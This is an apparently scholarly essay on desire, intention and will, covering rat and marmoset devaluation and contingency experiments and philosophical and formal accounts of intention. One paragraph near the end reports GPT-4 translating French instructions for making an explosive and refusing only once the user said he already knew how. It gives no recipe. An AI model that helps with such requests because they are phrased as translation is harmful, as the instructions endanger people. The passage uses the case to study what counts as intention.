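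### Rats that had to taste sucrose when thirsty

Dickinson and Dawson (1988, 1989) trained hungry rats to work for sucrose solution or food pellets, and then tested them when they were thirsty instead. The thirsty rats worked harder for the solution than for the pellets only if they had previously consumed both while thirsty.

Hunger works in the same way. According to *Animal emotion*, Balleine (1992) trained rats that were not hungry to press for an unfamiliar food, either protein pellets or a starchy solution. When he later made some of them hungry, they pressed no more than the others. Hunger increased pressing only in rats that had already eaten the food while hungry. Psychologists call this process incentive learning, because the animal has to learn what an outcome is worth to it in a particular bodily state.

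These results complicate a definition of desire by its causes, because going without water did not make these rats want the drink until they had tasted it while thirsty. A rat's body can need something that the rat does not yet want. An experimenter who skipped the tasting would have found that thirst made no difference and might have wrongly concluded that the rats were acting from habit.

### Changing what the action does

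Contingency degradation leaves the value of the outcome alone and changes how far the action causes it. The usual measure of contingency is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 60 per cent of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others, so ΔP is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The experimenter then adds free pellets in 60 per cent of the seconds in which the rat doesn't press. ΔP falls to 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely. But a pellet follows a press as often as before, so Thorndike's connection should be just as strong. Only an animal that keeps track of what happens when it doesn't press has a reason to slow down.

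Balleine and Dickinson gave rats a lever and a chain that earned different foods, then made one food equally likely whether or not the rats performed the action that earned it. The rats cut back mainly on that action.

Duan, Horst and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling one's world*, ran a similar experiment on marmosets, a kind of small monkey. The monkeys touched a shape on a screen to earn juice. In one session, for example, a touch earned strawberry juice with a probability of 0.1 in each second, and free strawberry juice arrived with a probability of 0.067 in each second without a touch. The monkeys touched the screen less than usual, but not when the free juice was strawberry and their touches earned blackcurrant, so free juice in general wasn't putting them off. Monkeys that got strawberry juice both ways might have had enough of it, which would make this partly a devaluation test.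 However, the decline came fairly early in the twelve-minute sessions.

Duan and colleagues then used drugs to temporarily switch off small regions of the brain. When they switched off area 24, near the front of the brain, the monkeys worked as hard for juice they could get free as for juice they could not. Switching off the caudate nucleus, a deeper region that receives signals from area 24, had the same effect. Switching off three other regions made no difference, and switching off a fourth seemed to make the monkeys more sensitive to whether they could get the juice free. The team tested each region in only three or four monkeys, but each monkey served as its own comparison.

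Brain damage can also change the result of one test but not the other, which is a good reason to run both. Griffiths and colleagues report that rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, another deep brain region, respond less to devaluation but normally to degradation. These rats seem to know what the lever does without being guided by the value of the food.

### The pigeon and the chicks

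Experimenters can go further with an omission schedule, in which the action prevents the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenter then gave food only on trials in which the pigeon didn't peck, so ΔP was 0 − 1 = −1.

At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got no food. Because the signal no longer came before food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials and can repeat indefinitely. The pigeon evidently pecked because of the signal, not because of how pecking affected the food.

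Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. A machine tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If the cup started 8 centimetres away and a chick walked 8 centimetres towards it, the chick would end up 16 centimetres from it. If the chick walked 8 centimetres in the other direction, the cup would catch up with it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking 16 centimetres forwards.

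Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup.

| What moved with the chick | Cup moved twice as far | Cup moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup and everything else the chick could see | 22% of trials successful | 94% |
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |

The chicks whose food moved away when they approached mostly walked towards it anyway. They were able to walk to a cup, since every group succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials when the machine was off.

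Hershberger took this as evidence that a chick works by feedback. It acts to bring what it sees closer to what it aims to see, and doubling the cup's movement makes its corrections increase the error. In an ordinary runway, the chick's approach therefore counts as goal-directed in the engineers' sense. It fails the belief criterion because the chick's walking forwards apparently doesn't depend on knowing that this brings food closer. Even so, it would be absurd to conclude that the chick didn't want to eat.

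### Allen and Bekoff's objections

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff criticised Heyes and Dickinson's approach in 1995. Their most general objection, taken from Quine, was that no one can test a belief or desire in isolation, because we can always save a hypothesis about one by changing our assumptions about something else. If devaluation has no effect, the rat may not have wanted sucrose, or the sickness may not have changed what it wanted. Heyes and Dickinson accepted this, but replied that their criteria were useful in practice even though they weren't logically decisive. They gave the thirsty rats as their own example of how a test can mislead.

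Heyes and Dickinson worried more about attributing desires where there are none than about missing real ones. People naturally explain a sunflower's turning by what it wants, and such explanations are very hard to dislodge. Heyes and Dickinson argued that nobody should take beliefs and desires in animals to be real unless someone can state when it would be wrong to attribute them. That is a fair demand, and Quine's objection does not help to meet it.

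Allen and Bekoff also suggested that the chicks might have believed that approaching the cup brings food. They reached it about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied by pointing to the pigeon. Repeatedly getting food by not pecking led it to start pecking again, but food that came without pecking could hardly strengthen a belief that pecking produces food. This argument seems decisive about the pigeon but less so about the chicks, because their overall success rates don't show whether they went through a similar cycle.

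Another objection was that a belief or desire can cause behaviour that is not a means to anything. A man who realises that he has insulted his host may blush, but not in order to achieve something. Similarly, Allen and Bekoff thought that an animal's response could fail the tests and still be a sign of a state with content, such as a predator's image of its prey. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone could tell such a response from one caused by a state with no content. They added that evolution makes mechanical behaviour look sensible in an animal's normal surroundings, so we have to observe the animal where the usual connections no longer hold.

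That is a good argument for using strange runways to find out about beliefs and desires, but a state can exist without our having a test for it. Allen and Bekoff also complained that the method neglects animals' evolutionary history, and the chicks' results give this some support. Food hardly ever moves away from a chick at twice its speed, so a chick could be quite good at learning what its actions do and still be unable to learn this. People have similar trouble when they first reverse a car with a trailer, even if someone has told them which way to turn the wheel.

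Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, recommends doing the experiments before fixing a definition. Chemists once recognised gold by its colour, density and hardness, but defining it by those properties would have prejudged whether it could occur in another form, as carbon does. On this view, the belief and desire criteria are a reasonable way to sort the first cases, and later work may revise them.

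### People who keep pressing

Practice appears to turn rats' actions into habits, but researchers have had great difficulty showing this reliably in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, whereas people who had practised for one day cut back. But in five experiments that Sanne de Wit and colleagues described in 2018, longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation. A joint study by four laboratories, published in 2022, also found no overall effect of the amount of training.

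People do have habits. The experiments may have failed because a few days of pressing a button is too little to form one, or because people think harder than usual about what they are doing when they know that a psychologist is watching. But the failures mean that we can't assume that a well-practised human action is a habit, or that insensitivity to devaluation measures what we ordinarily call a habit.

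Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often repeat actions that they know to be pointless. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019), in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, compared 27 patients with 27 healthy people. Participants could press a space bar or not in each second of a two-minute block, and rewards of 25 pence appeared with probabilities that changed from block to block. After each block, participants judged how far pressing had caused the rewards, from −100 (always prevented them) to 100 (always caused them). Four of the twelve blocks show the pattern:

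| P(reward) if pressing / not pressing | ΔP | Seconds with a press: healthy / patients | Average judgement: healthy / patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0 | 0.6 | 62% / 56% | 56 / 54 |
| 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.3 | 38% / 53% | 22 / 33 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0 | 29% / 38% | 10 / 8 |
| 0 / 0.6 | −0.6 | 20% / 21% | −55 / −33 |

Patients pressed more than healthy people when ΔP was 0.3, but the two groups did not differ reliably in their judgements. Vaghi and colleagues concluded that the patients knew what their actions did but did not use that knowledge. This fits what patients say about their own compulsions.

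I think this result is weaker evidence of habit than it looks. Pressing carried no penalty, and when ΔP was 0.3 it made a reward more likely. In the second row of the table, someone who pressed in 53 per cent of the seconds could expect about five more rewards than someone who pressed in 38 per cent, so the patients were doing the more profitable thing. Pressing was pointless when ΔP was 0, but there the difference between the groups was too small to be statistically reliable.

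*A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* reports a clearer gap between knowledge and action. Participants chose between two responses, one of which could lead to an attack. Many people in the group that kept making the harmful response had correctly revised both their beliefs about it and how much they valued it. A person can therefore fail the test despite having the right belief and the right desire.

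### A causal definition of an agent

*Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, similarly defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A stone holding a door open would behave the same way if doors worked differently, so it isn't an agent.

Kenton and colleagues give each variable in a causal model a mechanism, the rule that determines it from its causes. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on the right. The model has three variables: the direction the mouse chooses, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism behind its choice is its policy, and the mechanism behind where it ends up depends on the floor. If the floor were icy and the mouse slid to the opposite end nine times in ten, its best chance of getting the cheese would be to head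 left. We change only the floor and see whether the policy changes. If it does, the mouse's choice counts as a decision.

We can describe the rat in the same way, as a chain from pressing to a pellet to a pleasant meal. Contingency degradation changes the mechanism that links pressing to pellets, and an omission schedule reverses it. Devaluation changes the mechanism that links pellets to a pleasant meal, because the pellets now cause nausea. A rat that responds to both changes meets the belief and desire criteria, and its pressing is also a decision in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

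Their method can also identify what a system wants for its own sake. We disconnect an outcome from everything it causes, then check whether the policy still responds to changes in what causes the outcome. For example, we could arrange for pellets to have no effect on hunger. If the rat still adjusted its pressing to whether the lever delivered pellets, then pellets would be one of its final goals. Measures that only score how well a goal predicts behaviour can't distinguish final goals from instrumental ones.

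The definition is easier to satisfy than the animal tests, because it doesn't restrict how the system comes to change its policy. To test a learning program, we may have to retrain it in the altered world and compare the two policies. Adams's well-practised rats would pass by that standard, since they too pressed less once the lever started delivering the pellets they disliked. They failed the devaluation test only because it gave them no chance to relearn. Even a thermostat might pass if we let an engineer rewire it for a heater that worked in reverse, though it would then be more natural to call the engineer the agent.

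The game-playing program DQN meets one of the two standards but not the other. It would learn a different policy if the game awarded points differently, so it is an agent on this definition. But if we changed the points without letting it learn any further, it would play as before. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes an influential proposal that habits in animals work like programs of this kind, which store the value of each action, while goal-directed behaviour works like programs that use a model of what each action leads to.

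### What passing and failing show

If a rat keeps pressing a lever for pellets it won't eat, a desire for pellets isn't driving the pressing at that moment. This doesn't show that rats with the same training never want pellets, since those that weren't made sick eat them eagerly.

It also doesn't show that a habit can operate without any desire at all. Someone driving home makes most of the turns out of habit, and might find herself outside her old house a week after moving. But she was in the car because she wanted to get home. A hundred years ago the psychologist Kurt Lewin argued that associations between situations and responses don't provide motivation, and Eder and Dignath (2021), in *Associations do not energize behavior*, conclude that he was right. In one of Lewin's examples, someone who wants to post a letter puts it in the first letterbox she notices. If the association alone had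 moved her, she should respond even more readily to the next letterbox, but she ignores it. If Lewin was right, a habit determines what someone does, but the motivation to do it comes from something else, which may be a desire for something other than the outcome the experimenter devalued.

Passing both tests is good evidence that an animal represents an outcome and acts on the value it gives that outcome. Neither a thermostat's feedback nor a pigeon's pecking requires this. An animal can do it without thinking about its reasons. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that rats, dogs and infants fit their actions to a purpose without being aware of any reason for them, as we may do when we run for a bus.

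Passing these tests doesn't require feeling either. Suppose a simple program stores a probability of 0.1 that pressing the lever gives sucrose and 0.1 that pulling the chain gives pellets, along with a value of 10 for sucrose and 8 for pellets. It multiplies probability by value, gets 1 for the lever and 0.8 for the chain, and presses the lever. It switches to the chain at once if we set the value of sucrose to 0, and it also switches if we tell it that sucrose now arrives just as often without pressing. The program meets both criteria, but few people would think that it feels anything or that it wants sucrose.

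Dickinson and Balleine have suggested that animals differ in this respect. They think a rat learns what sucrose is worth to it by feeling how good it is to drink when thirsty, which would explain why the thirsty rats had to taste it first. This account is plausible, but the need to taste doesn't establish it, because a programmer could give the program the same limitation by letting it revise the value of sucrose only after receiving some.

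## What does intention add to desire?

The excited rat that falls on the lever does not press it intentionally, even though its belief and desire cause the press. Philosophers have found it hard to say what is missing.

Donald Davidson gave the standard account in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (2004) state the equivalence that many readers take to underlie it, that someone does a thing intentionally if and only if she does it for a reason. A reason, for Davidson, is a desire or similar attitude together with a belief that the action would serve it. Suppose a woman flips a switch because she wants light. She may also want to annoy her sleeping flatmate and know that the light will do so, although this plays no part in her action. Davidson argued that she acted on the first reason and merely had the second because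 only the first caused her to act.

On this account, an act is intentional when a desire and a fitting belief together cause it, and no separate state of intending is needed. In a footnote, Davidson looked forward to a statement of sufficient conditions for intentional action. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he calls that footnote optimistic and says that a later essay of his, from 1973, contradicts it.

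### The nervous climber

The 1973 essay describes a climber holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he didn't let go intentionally. As Brewer points out, acting for a reason takes more than having a reason that both causes the act and makes sense of it.

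The obvious repair is to require that the belief and desire cause the act in the right way. But this makes the definition circular unless we can say what the right way is without mentioning intention.

Requiring the cause to be direct, with no attack of nerves in between, would rule out cases where nerves are part of how a person acts, as when a sprinter starts faster because she is nervous. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, takes the immediate cause in cases like the climber's to be the agent's awareness of the desire. One might therefore require that the desire itself cause the movement, but people often act because they notice what they want.

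Another approach replaces the belief and desire with an intention. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* describes theories on which someone does a thing intentionally only if she intended to do it. These theories leave intention undefined, and they don't exclude every climber who loses his grip by accident. A climber who decides to let go in ten seconds' time might be so horrified by his decision that his fingers slip at once.

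A better proposal is that the movement must match the details of what the agent has reason to do. If the climber had meant to let go slowly, or with his left hand first, an intentional release would have happened that way. But his nervousness would have loosened his grip in the same way whatever he had meant. Harry Frankfurt proposed looking at what happens during a movement instead of at what caused it. A driver who coasts downhill because she is happy with her speed is still guiding the car if she is ready to brake. The climber wasn't guiding his grip, because he couldn't have tightened it. However, Frankfurt had to distinguish guidance by a person from guidance by a mechanism inside her, such as the one that regulates the size of her pupils.

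Davidson thought it was hopeless to try to specify the right kind of cause, and Keil defends him in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. Their view seems too pessimistic about the climber, because the matching and guidance conditions both rule out his case without mentioning intention. It is harder to say how closely a movement must match the agent's reasons, or what makes guidance the agent's own.

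### Anscombe's question

In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense of asking for the person's reason. If someone asks the climber why he let go, he can reject the question by saying that his hands were shaking. If he said "no particular reason", the question would still apply. A man who doesn't know that the plank he is sawing is Smith's can also reject the question of why he is sawing Smith's plank. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, but it is intentional only under the first description.

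Anscombe also thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe it. The climber has to feel the rope slipping to know that he is letting go, but someone who lets go on purpose doesn't. Davidson's example of a man making ten carbon copies seems to count against this. The man presses hard on the top sheet without knowing whether the tenth copy is legible, yet if it is, he has made ten copies intentionally. Hunter, in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, argues that the two philosophers held remarkably similar views. The man does at least know that he is writing and pressing hard.

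This test sorts the cases well, but it is hard to turn into a definition. To explain which "Why?" is relevant, we have to say that it asks for a reason for acting, and the climber case showed how hard it is to explain what acting for a reason is. We also can't put the question to a cat stalking a bird, though Anscombe accepted that animals have intentions.

### Plans

Anscombe distinguished acting intentionally, acting with a certain intention, and intending to act. Davidson at first thought that acting with an intention was the basic notion and intending would be easy to explain. He later found intending the hardest of the three to explain and decided that the others depended on it. Someone can intend to get a drink after a phone call and then fall asleep before the call ends. She never acts on her intention, so it can't consist in how an action came about.

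In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention is not a kind of desire, even a person's strongest one. Suppose that at noon a woman wants to see a film this evening more than she wants to go swimming, but hasn't made up her mind. She may go on comparing the two all afternoon. If she decides on the film, she stops comparing them and won't start again without some new reason. She now has to work out how to get to the cinema. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows Bratman in saying that an intention gives a person problems to solve, rules out conflicting intentions and leads her to track whether she is succeeding. If a friend invites the woman to dinner at the same time as the film, she may want to accept, but she can't reasonably intend to go unless she changes her plan.

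Bratman thought people need intentions because they have little time to think and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. An agent that could instantly recalculate the best option at every moment might manage without them. The simple program that chooses between a lever and a chain does this, so it has nothing like an intention in Bratman's sense. A rat that passes the devaluation and contingency tests may not have one either.

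These roles also separate what someone intends from what they merely expect. Bratman compared two bomber pilots who both expect to kill children. One intends to kill them to terrorise the enemy, while the other intends to destroy a munitions factory next to their school. Suppose each considers a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the children. The first must reject the idea because it would defeat his plan, but the second has no such reason.

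Bratman also argued that someone can do something intentionally without intending to do it. In another of his examples, an ambidextrous man plays two video games at once, one with each hand. He knows that he can hit either target but not both, because the machines are linked. He tries for both and hits the left one, which he surely does intentionally. If he had intended to hit it, he would presumably also have intended to hit the right one, and he would have known that he couldn't fulfil both intentions. Bratman concluded that he had neither intention. One could reply that consistency is only a rule for reasonable planning, which the player has a good excuse for breaking. But if Bratman is right, it is a mistake to explain intentional action in terms of a matching intention.

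### The toxin

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will check at midnight whether she has the intention, and if she does, she will get the money before it is time to drink. She needn't drink the toxin, but she may not arrange outside incentives, such as a bet that she would lose by not drinking.

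She has an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin. But by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink it, and since she can foresee this at midnight, it seems she can't form the intention. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for the intended act, and that the benefits of having an intention are not enough to produce it.

This doesn't yet distinguish intention from desire, because people can't start wanting something just because someone would pay them to want it. The difference appears if she is already slightly curious about the toxin. She could collect the money at once if the billionaire were paying for a desire to drink it, but not if he were paying for an intention, because her curiosity is too weak to make her accept a day's illness and she expects not to drink it.

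The puzzle is awkward for Bratman's theory that intentions resist reconsideration unless something new comes up. On that theory, she could decide at midnight to drink and then not reconsider, since she will learn nothing unexpected by the afternoon. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that it is rational to form the intention and drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Bratman disagreed, arguing that in the afternoon only what she can still affect matters. His answer is more plausible, but it means that the stability of an intention can't be a simple rule against changing one's mind.

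### A goal at a late stage

Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, accepts most of what Bratman says about intentions but denies that they are a separate kind of state. He thinks an intention is a goal that has passed through several stages. Something activates the goal, and the agent judges that it is possible and won't come about without her. She chooses it over competing goals, checks that it fits her other intentions, and believes that she can at least try to achieve it. She then commits herself and makes a plan, or decides to make one. Castelfranchi's example is a man who decides in February to go to Capri at Easter. He isn't doing anything about it yet, but his decision already limits how he can spend his time and money.

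On this view, a goal counts as an intention because of its history and its current relations to other things, just as a man counts as a husband because he got married and still is. Audi (1991), in *Intention, cognitive commitment, and planning*, similarly treats intending as a commitment made up partly of belief and partly of motivation. If these accounts are right, we might define intention in terms of goals and beliefs. But choosing to go to Capri ordinarily means forming an intention to go, and being committed to going is nearly the same as intending to go. The definition will therefore be circular unless someone can explain choice and commitment without relying on the idea of intention.

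### Persistent choice

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, tried to do this in 1990 using formal logic. They started with the courses that events could take, as far as the agent believes. The agent prefers some of these, and anything true in all the ones she has chosen is a goal of hers. She has a persistent goal that *p* if she meets three conditions:

1. She believes that *p* is not true now.
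2. She has the goal that *p* be true later.
3. She will not give up this goal until she believes either that *p* has come true or that it never will.

To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of having done it after believing, immediately beforehand, that one was about to do it. The belief condition deals with an example of Chisholm's, in which a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him gets so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man didn't believe he was about to run over his uncle, so the accident doesn't carry out an intention to do that.

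The third condition separates aims from side effects. Someone having a tooth filled may believe that it is bound to hurt. In every course of events she considers possible, a filling comes with pain, so pain counts as a goal in the technical sense. But it isn't a persistent goal, because she will drop it if the dentist offers an anaesthetic.

Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, reports an objection from the computer scientist Munindar Singh. The first condition requires a person to believe that what she intends is not already true, so someone who has just knocked on a door can't intend to knock again. Creel adds an operator to the logic to avoid problems of this kind, and the fault seems to be in the notation.

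The third condition has a deeper problem, because people also drop intentions when their reasons disappear. A woman who intended to go swimming with a friend may stay at home when the friend cancels, though she knows she could still swim. Cohen and Levesque allowed for this by letting a goal depend on a background condition. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) describes intentions that last only while their utility stays above a certain level. Allowing for such cases is more realistic, but the more grounds we allow for dropping an intention, the less it differs from a desire that is strong at the moment. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that one textbook calls the search for a formal definition of intention "the road to hell", and that there is still no agreed definition.

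### Fixing the outcome

Cohen and Levesque's definition also covers intentions for the future. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, instead ask what someone intended by an act she performed. In their test, an outcome is fixed as her act would have made it, whatever she does. If some other act then becomes at least as good for her, she was acting to affect that outcome.

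In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a restaurant table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with a woman called Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis values Rufus's death at 100, Sibella's death at 0 and going to jail at −200. He is sure the bomb will kill them both and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance he will go to jail, so the expected value of planting it is 100 − 20 = 80. In a second version, he values each death at 50, and the expected value is still 80.

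| Outcome fixed in advance | Value of not planting: Louis wants only Rufus dead | Value of not planting: Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus dies | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella dies | 0 | 50 |
| Both die | 100 | 100 |

In the first version, Louis would leave the bomb at home if Rufus were going to die anyway, but not if only Sibella were. So he aims to kill Rufus, and Sibella's death is a side effect. In the second, guaranteeing either death alone wouldn't stop him, since 50 is less than 80, but guaranteeing both would. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another act at least as good, and they say he acted to affect everything in that set. It has to be the smallest because guaranteeing both deaths would also stop Louis in the first version, although Sibella's death contributes nothing.

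The test shows which outcomes someone is trying to affect, but not which result they intend. A surgeon who performs a risky operation is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but the test doesn't establish that the surgeon intends the patient to live. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the intended result is the best one the agent considers possible, which here is survival.

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies the test to a man who bombs his own plane for the insurance. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him, the passengers' deaths −10, and going shopping instead 1. Planting the bomb is worth 90. If the plane were going to explode anyway, he could go shopping and get 100 − 10 + 1 = 91, so he intends the explosion as a means. If only the deaths were fixed, shopping would be worth −9 and he would still plant the bomb, so he doesn't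 intend the deaths. A test quoted in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) gives the same answer. It counts an effect as intended if the agent would regard the act as a failure without it, and the bomber would not think he had failed if everyone survived.

English courts can still convict the bomber of murder, because a jury may find that he intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and he knew it. Ashton calls this oblique intent and defines it by how likely the side effect is if the plan succeeds. The bomber can't avoid a finding of oblique intent by using a bomb that has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, because the passengers would almost certainly die if it did. This legal sense of "intend" serves to assign blame, which people could easily avoid if only their aims counted.

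The test's result depends on what we compare the act with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if we compare the job with having none, but he intends only to impress her if we compare it with another job at the same pay. Ashton also questions whether we can assign a utility to impossible outcomes, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded.

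Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss the climber. They count an act as intended if the agent had an alternative and expected none to be better, and they argue that the climber had no alternative by the time he let go. That is probably true. But if we count holding on as an option, their definition implies that he intended to let go, since letting go suited him best. So the definition doesn't solve Davidson's problem, because we have to decide whether he was in control before we can apply it.

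### Two faults and a repair

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find two faults in the rule that the intended result is the best possible one. Under this rule, an agent can count as intending something it can't influence, and as not intending the result it acted for. Their example is a program that recommends videos. Suppose it scores 1 if the user watches, 0 if he leaves, and 2 if he falls asleep with the app running. He falls asleep one time in ten, whatever the program shows him. While awake, he watches addictive videos and leaves when shown dull ones.

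Addictive videos score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 on average, and dull ones score 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The best possible result is that he falls asleep, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule the program intends him to fall asleep and doesn't intend him to watch.

Ward and colleagues solve this by holding the outcome fixed only in the smallest set of situations that is enough. If the user were certain to watch whenever he stayed awake, dull videos would also score 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so nothing needs to be held fixed for the times when he falls asleep. The program therefore intends him to watch when he is awake and has no intention about his falling asleep. They prove that, on their definition, agents intentionally cause only what their decisions cause according to their own model of the world.

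They also offer a version that observers can test by changing the world and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. One program had learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the far end. When experimenters put a coin in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it had not been aiming for the coin. A similar test is to give a rat pellets whether or not it presses a lever. If it then presses less, it would count as having pressed with the intention of getting pellets, even if it can't plan anything. In this sense, intention adds very little to a desire that someone acts on.

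The observers' version agrees with the original if the agent always does what is best for it, however the world changes, and switches only when it would gain. It is doubtful whether the test works for language models. GPT-4, a model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what it was translating until he named it, or that his remark changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The same behaviour fits different beliefs and desires, which is a familiar difficulty.

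All these causal definitions take the agent's beliefs and utilities as given, or assume that the agent is pursuing some utility well. They can show which of Louis's desires his act served, but not what makes something one of his desires. A more recent method, from *Intentional policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2026), has the same limit. It infers intentions from recordings of game-playing programs and human drivers by estimating how committed they are to a desired outcome, but a person first has to propose what the program or driver might desire.

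### What people count as intentional

People sometimes judge side effects to be intentional. In a 2003 study by Joshua Knobe, participants read about a company chairman who approves a plan for profit, knowing it will harm the environment and saying he doesn't care. Most said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the plan would help the environment instead, most said he did not help it intentionally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test treats the two cases alike, because the chairman would want his profits whatever happened to the environment.

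Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, suspected that such an odd chairman was a poor guide to everyday judgements. They asked 131 people to make up examples of someone acting intentionally and unintentionally, and to explain each one. Coders then sorted the explanations, including those for 322 intentional actions:

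| Explanation for why the action was intentional | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| He intended it or did it on purpose | 21% |
| He decided or chose to do it | 19% |
| He thought about it or planned it beforehand | 18% |
| He wanted to | 15% |
| He did it in order to achieve something | 14% |
| People normally do such things intentionally | 10% |

Participants used the word "belief" or a related word only four times in the 322 cases, and two of those referred to the participant's own beliefs. This is weak evidence against Davidson's account, because anyone who does one thing to achieve another presumably believes that it might work. The most common explanation, "he intended to", is also the least informative, because it adds little to "he did it intentionally".

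The most common explanation for unintentional actions was a lack of intention, at 27 per cent, followed by a lack of desire at 13 per cent and inattention at 10 per cent. Almost nobody mentioned the lack of a decision, though decisions were the second most common explanation for intentional acts. Skulmowski and colleagues infer that people see a decision as a clear sign that an act was intentional, but that the absence of one matters much less to them. This fits everyday cases such as scratching an itch, which people can do intentionally without deciding to. But people may also have left out decisions because they tend to explain an event by what stands out about it. When a man knocks a glass off the breakfast table, his inattention stands out more than his not having decided to do it.

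## What does having a will add to desire and intention?

A smoker who resolves to quit and then intentionally lights a cigarette may say afterwards that he smoked against his will. This seems impossible under Harry Frankfurt's definition of a person's will as the desire that moves them all the way to action, because the smoker's will was then his desire for the cigarette. Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" explains the smoker's complaint by adding desires about desires.

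### Desires about desires

Besides the will, Frankfurt used three terms, which Sider, in *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, defines in much this way:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

A doctor who treats addicts might want to know what craving feels like, and so want to want heroin. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, because he doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

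Frankfurt then compared three addicts who all crave a drug and take it. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and wants that desire to be the one he acts on. The willing addict is glad to be addicted and would try to renew his craving if it faded. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but has no preference about which one moves him to act. Frankfurt counted small children and all non-human animals as wantons.

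Frankfurt held that someone has freedom of the will if she is free to have the will she wants. The unwilling addict lacks this freedom, and so does the willing addict, because his craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. But the willing addict takes the drug "of his own free will", since the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by, and Frankfurt thought this was enough to make him morally responsible.

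Frankfurt defines an agent's will as the desire that moves it to act, so a rat that presses a lever because it wants sugar has a will. The rat lacks a second-order volition, which requires an ability to represent its own desires. The will differs from intention, since a smoker may intend to quit until the moment he lights up.

### Which desire speaks for the person?

Frankfurt also wanted to explain why the unwilling addict's craving seems foreign to him, although it is as much a part of his mind as his wish to abstain. He proposed that the addict identifies with the desire that his second-order volition favours. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is only another desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire. The addict might want his wish to abstain to win, but also want his craving to win because he likes to think of himself as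 a rebel. He might not care which of these volitions prevails. A third-order volition could favour one of them, but the same objection would apply to it.

Frankfurt anticipated this regress in 1971. He wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson replies that this either ends the series of higher-order desires arbitrarily or relies on commitment instead of those desires. And people can commit to a course of action directly, without first considering their desires.

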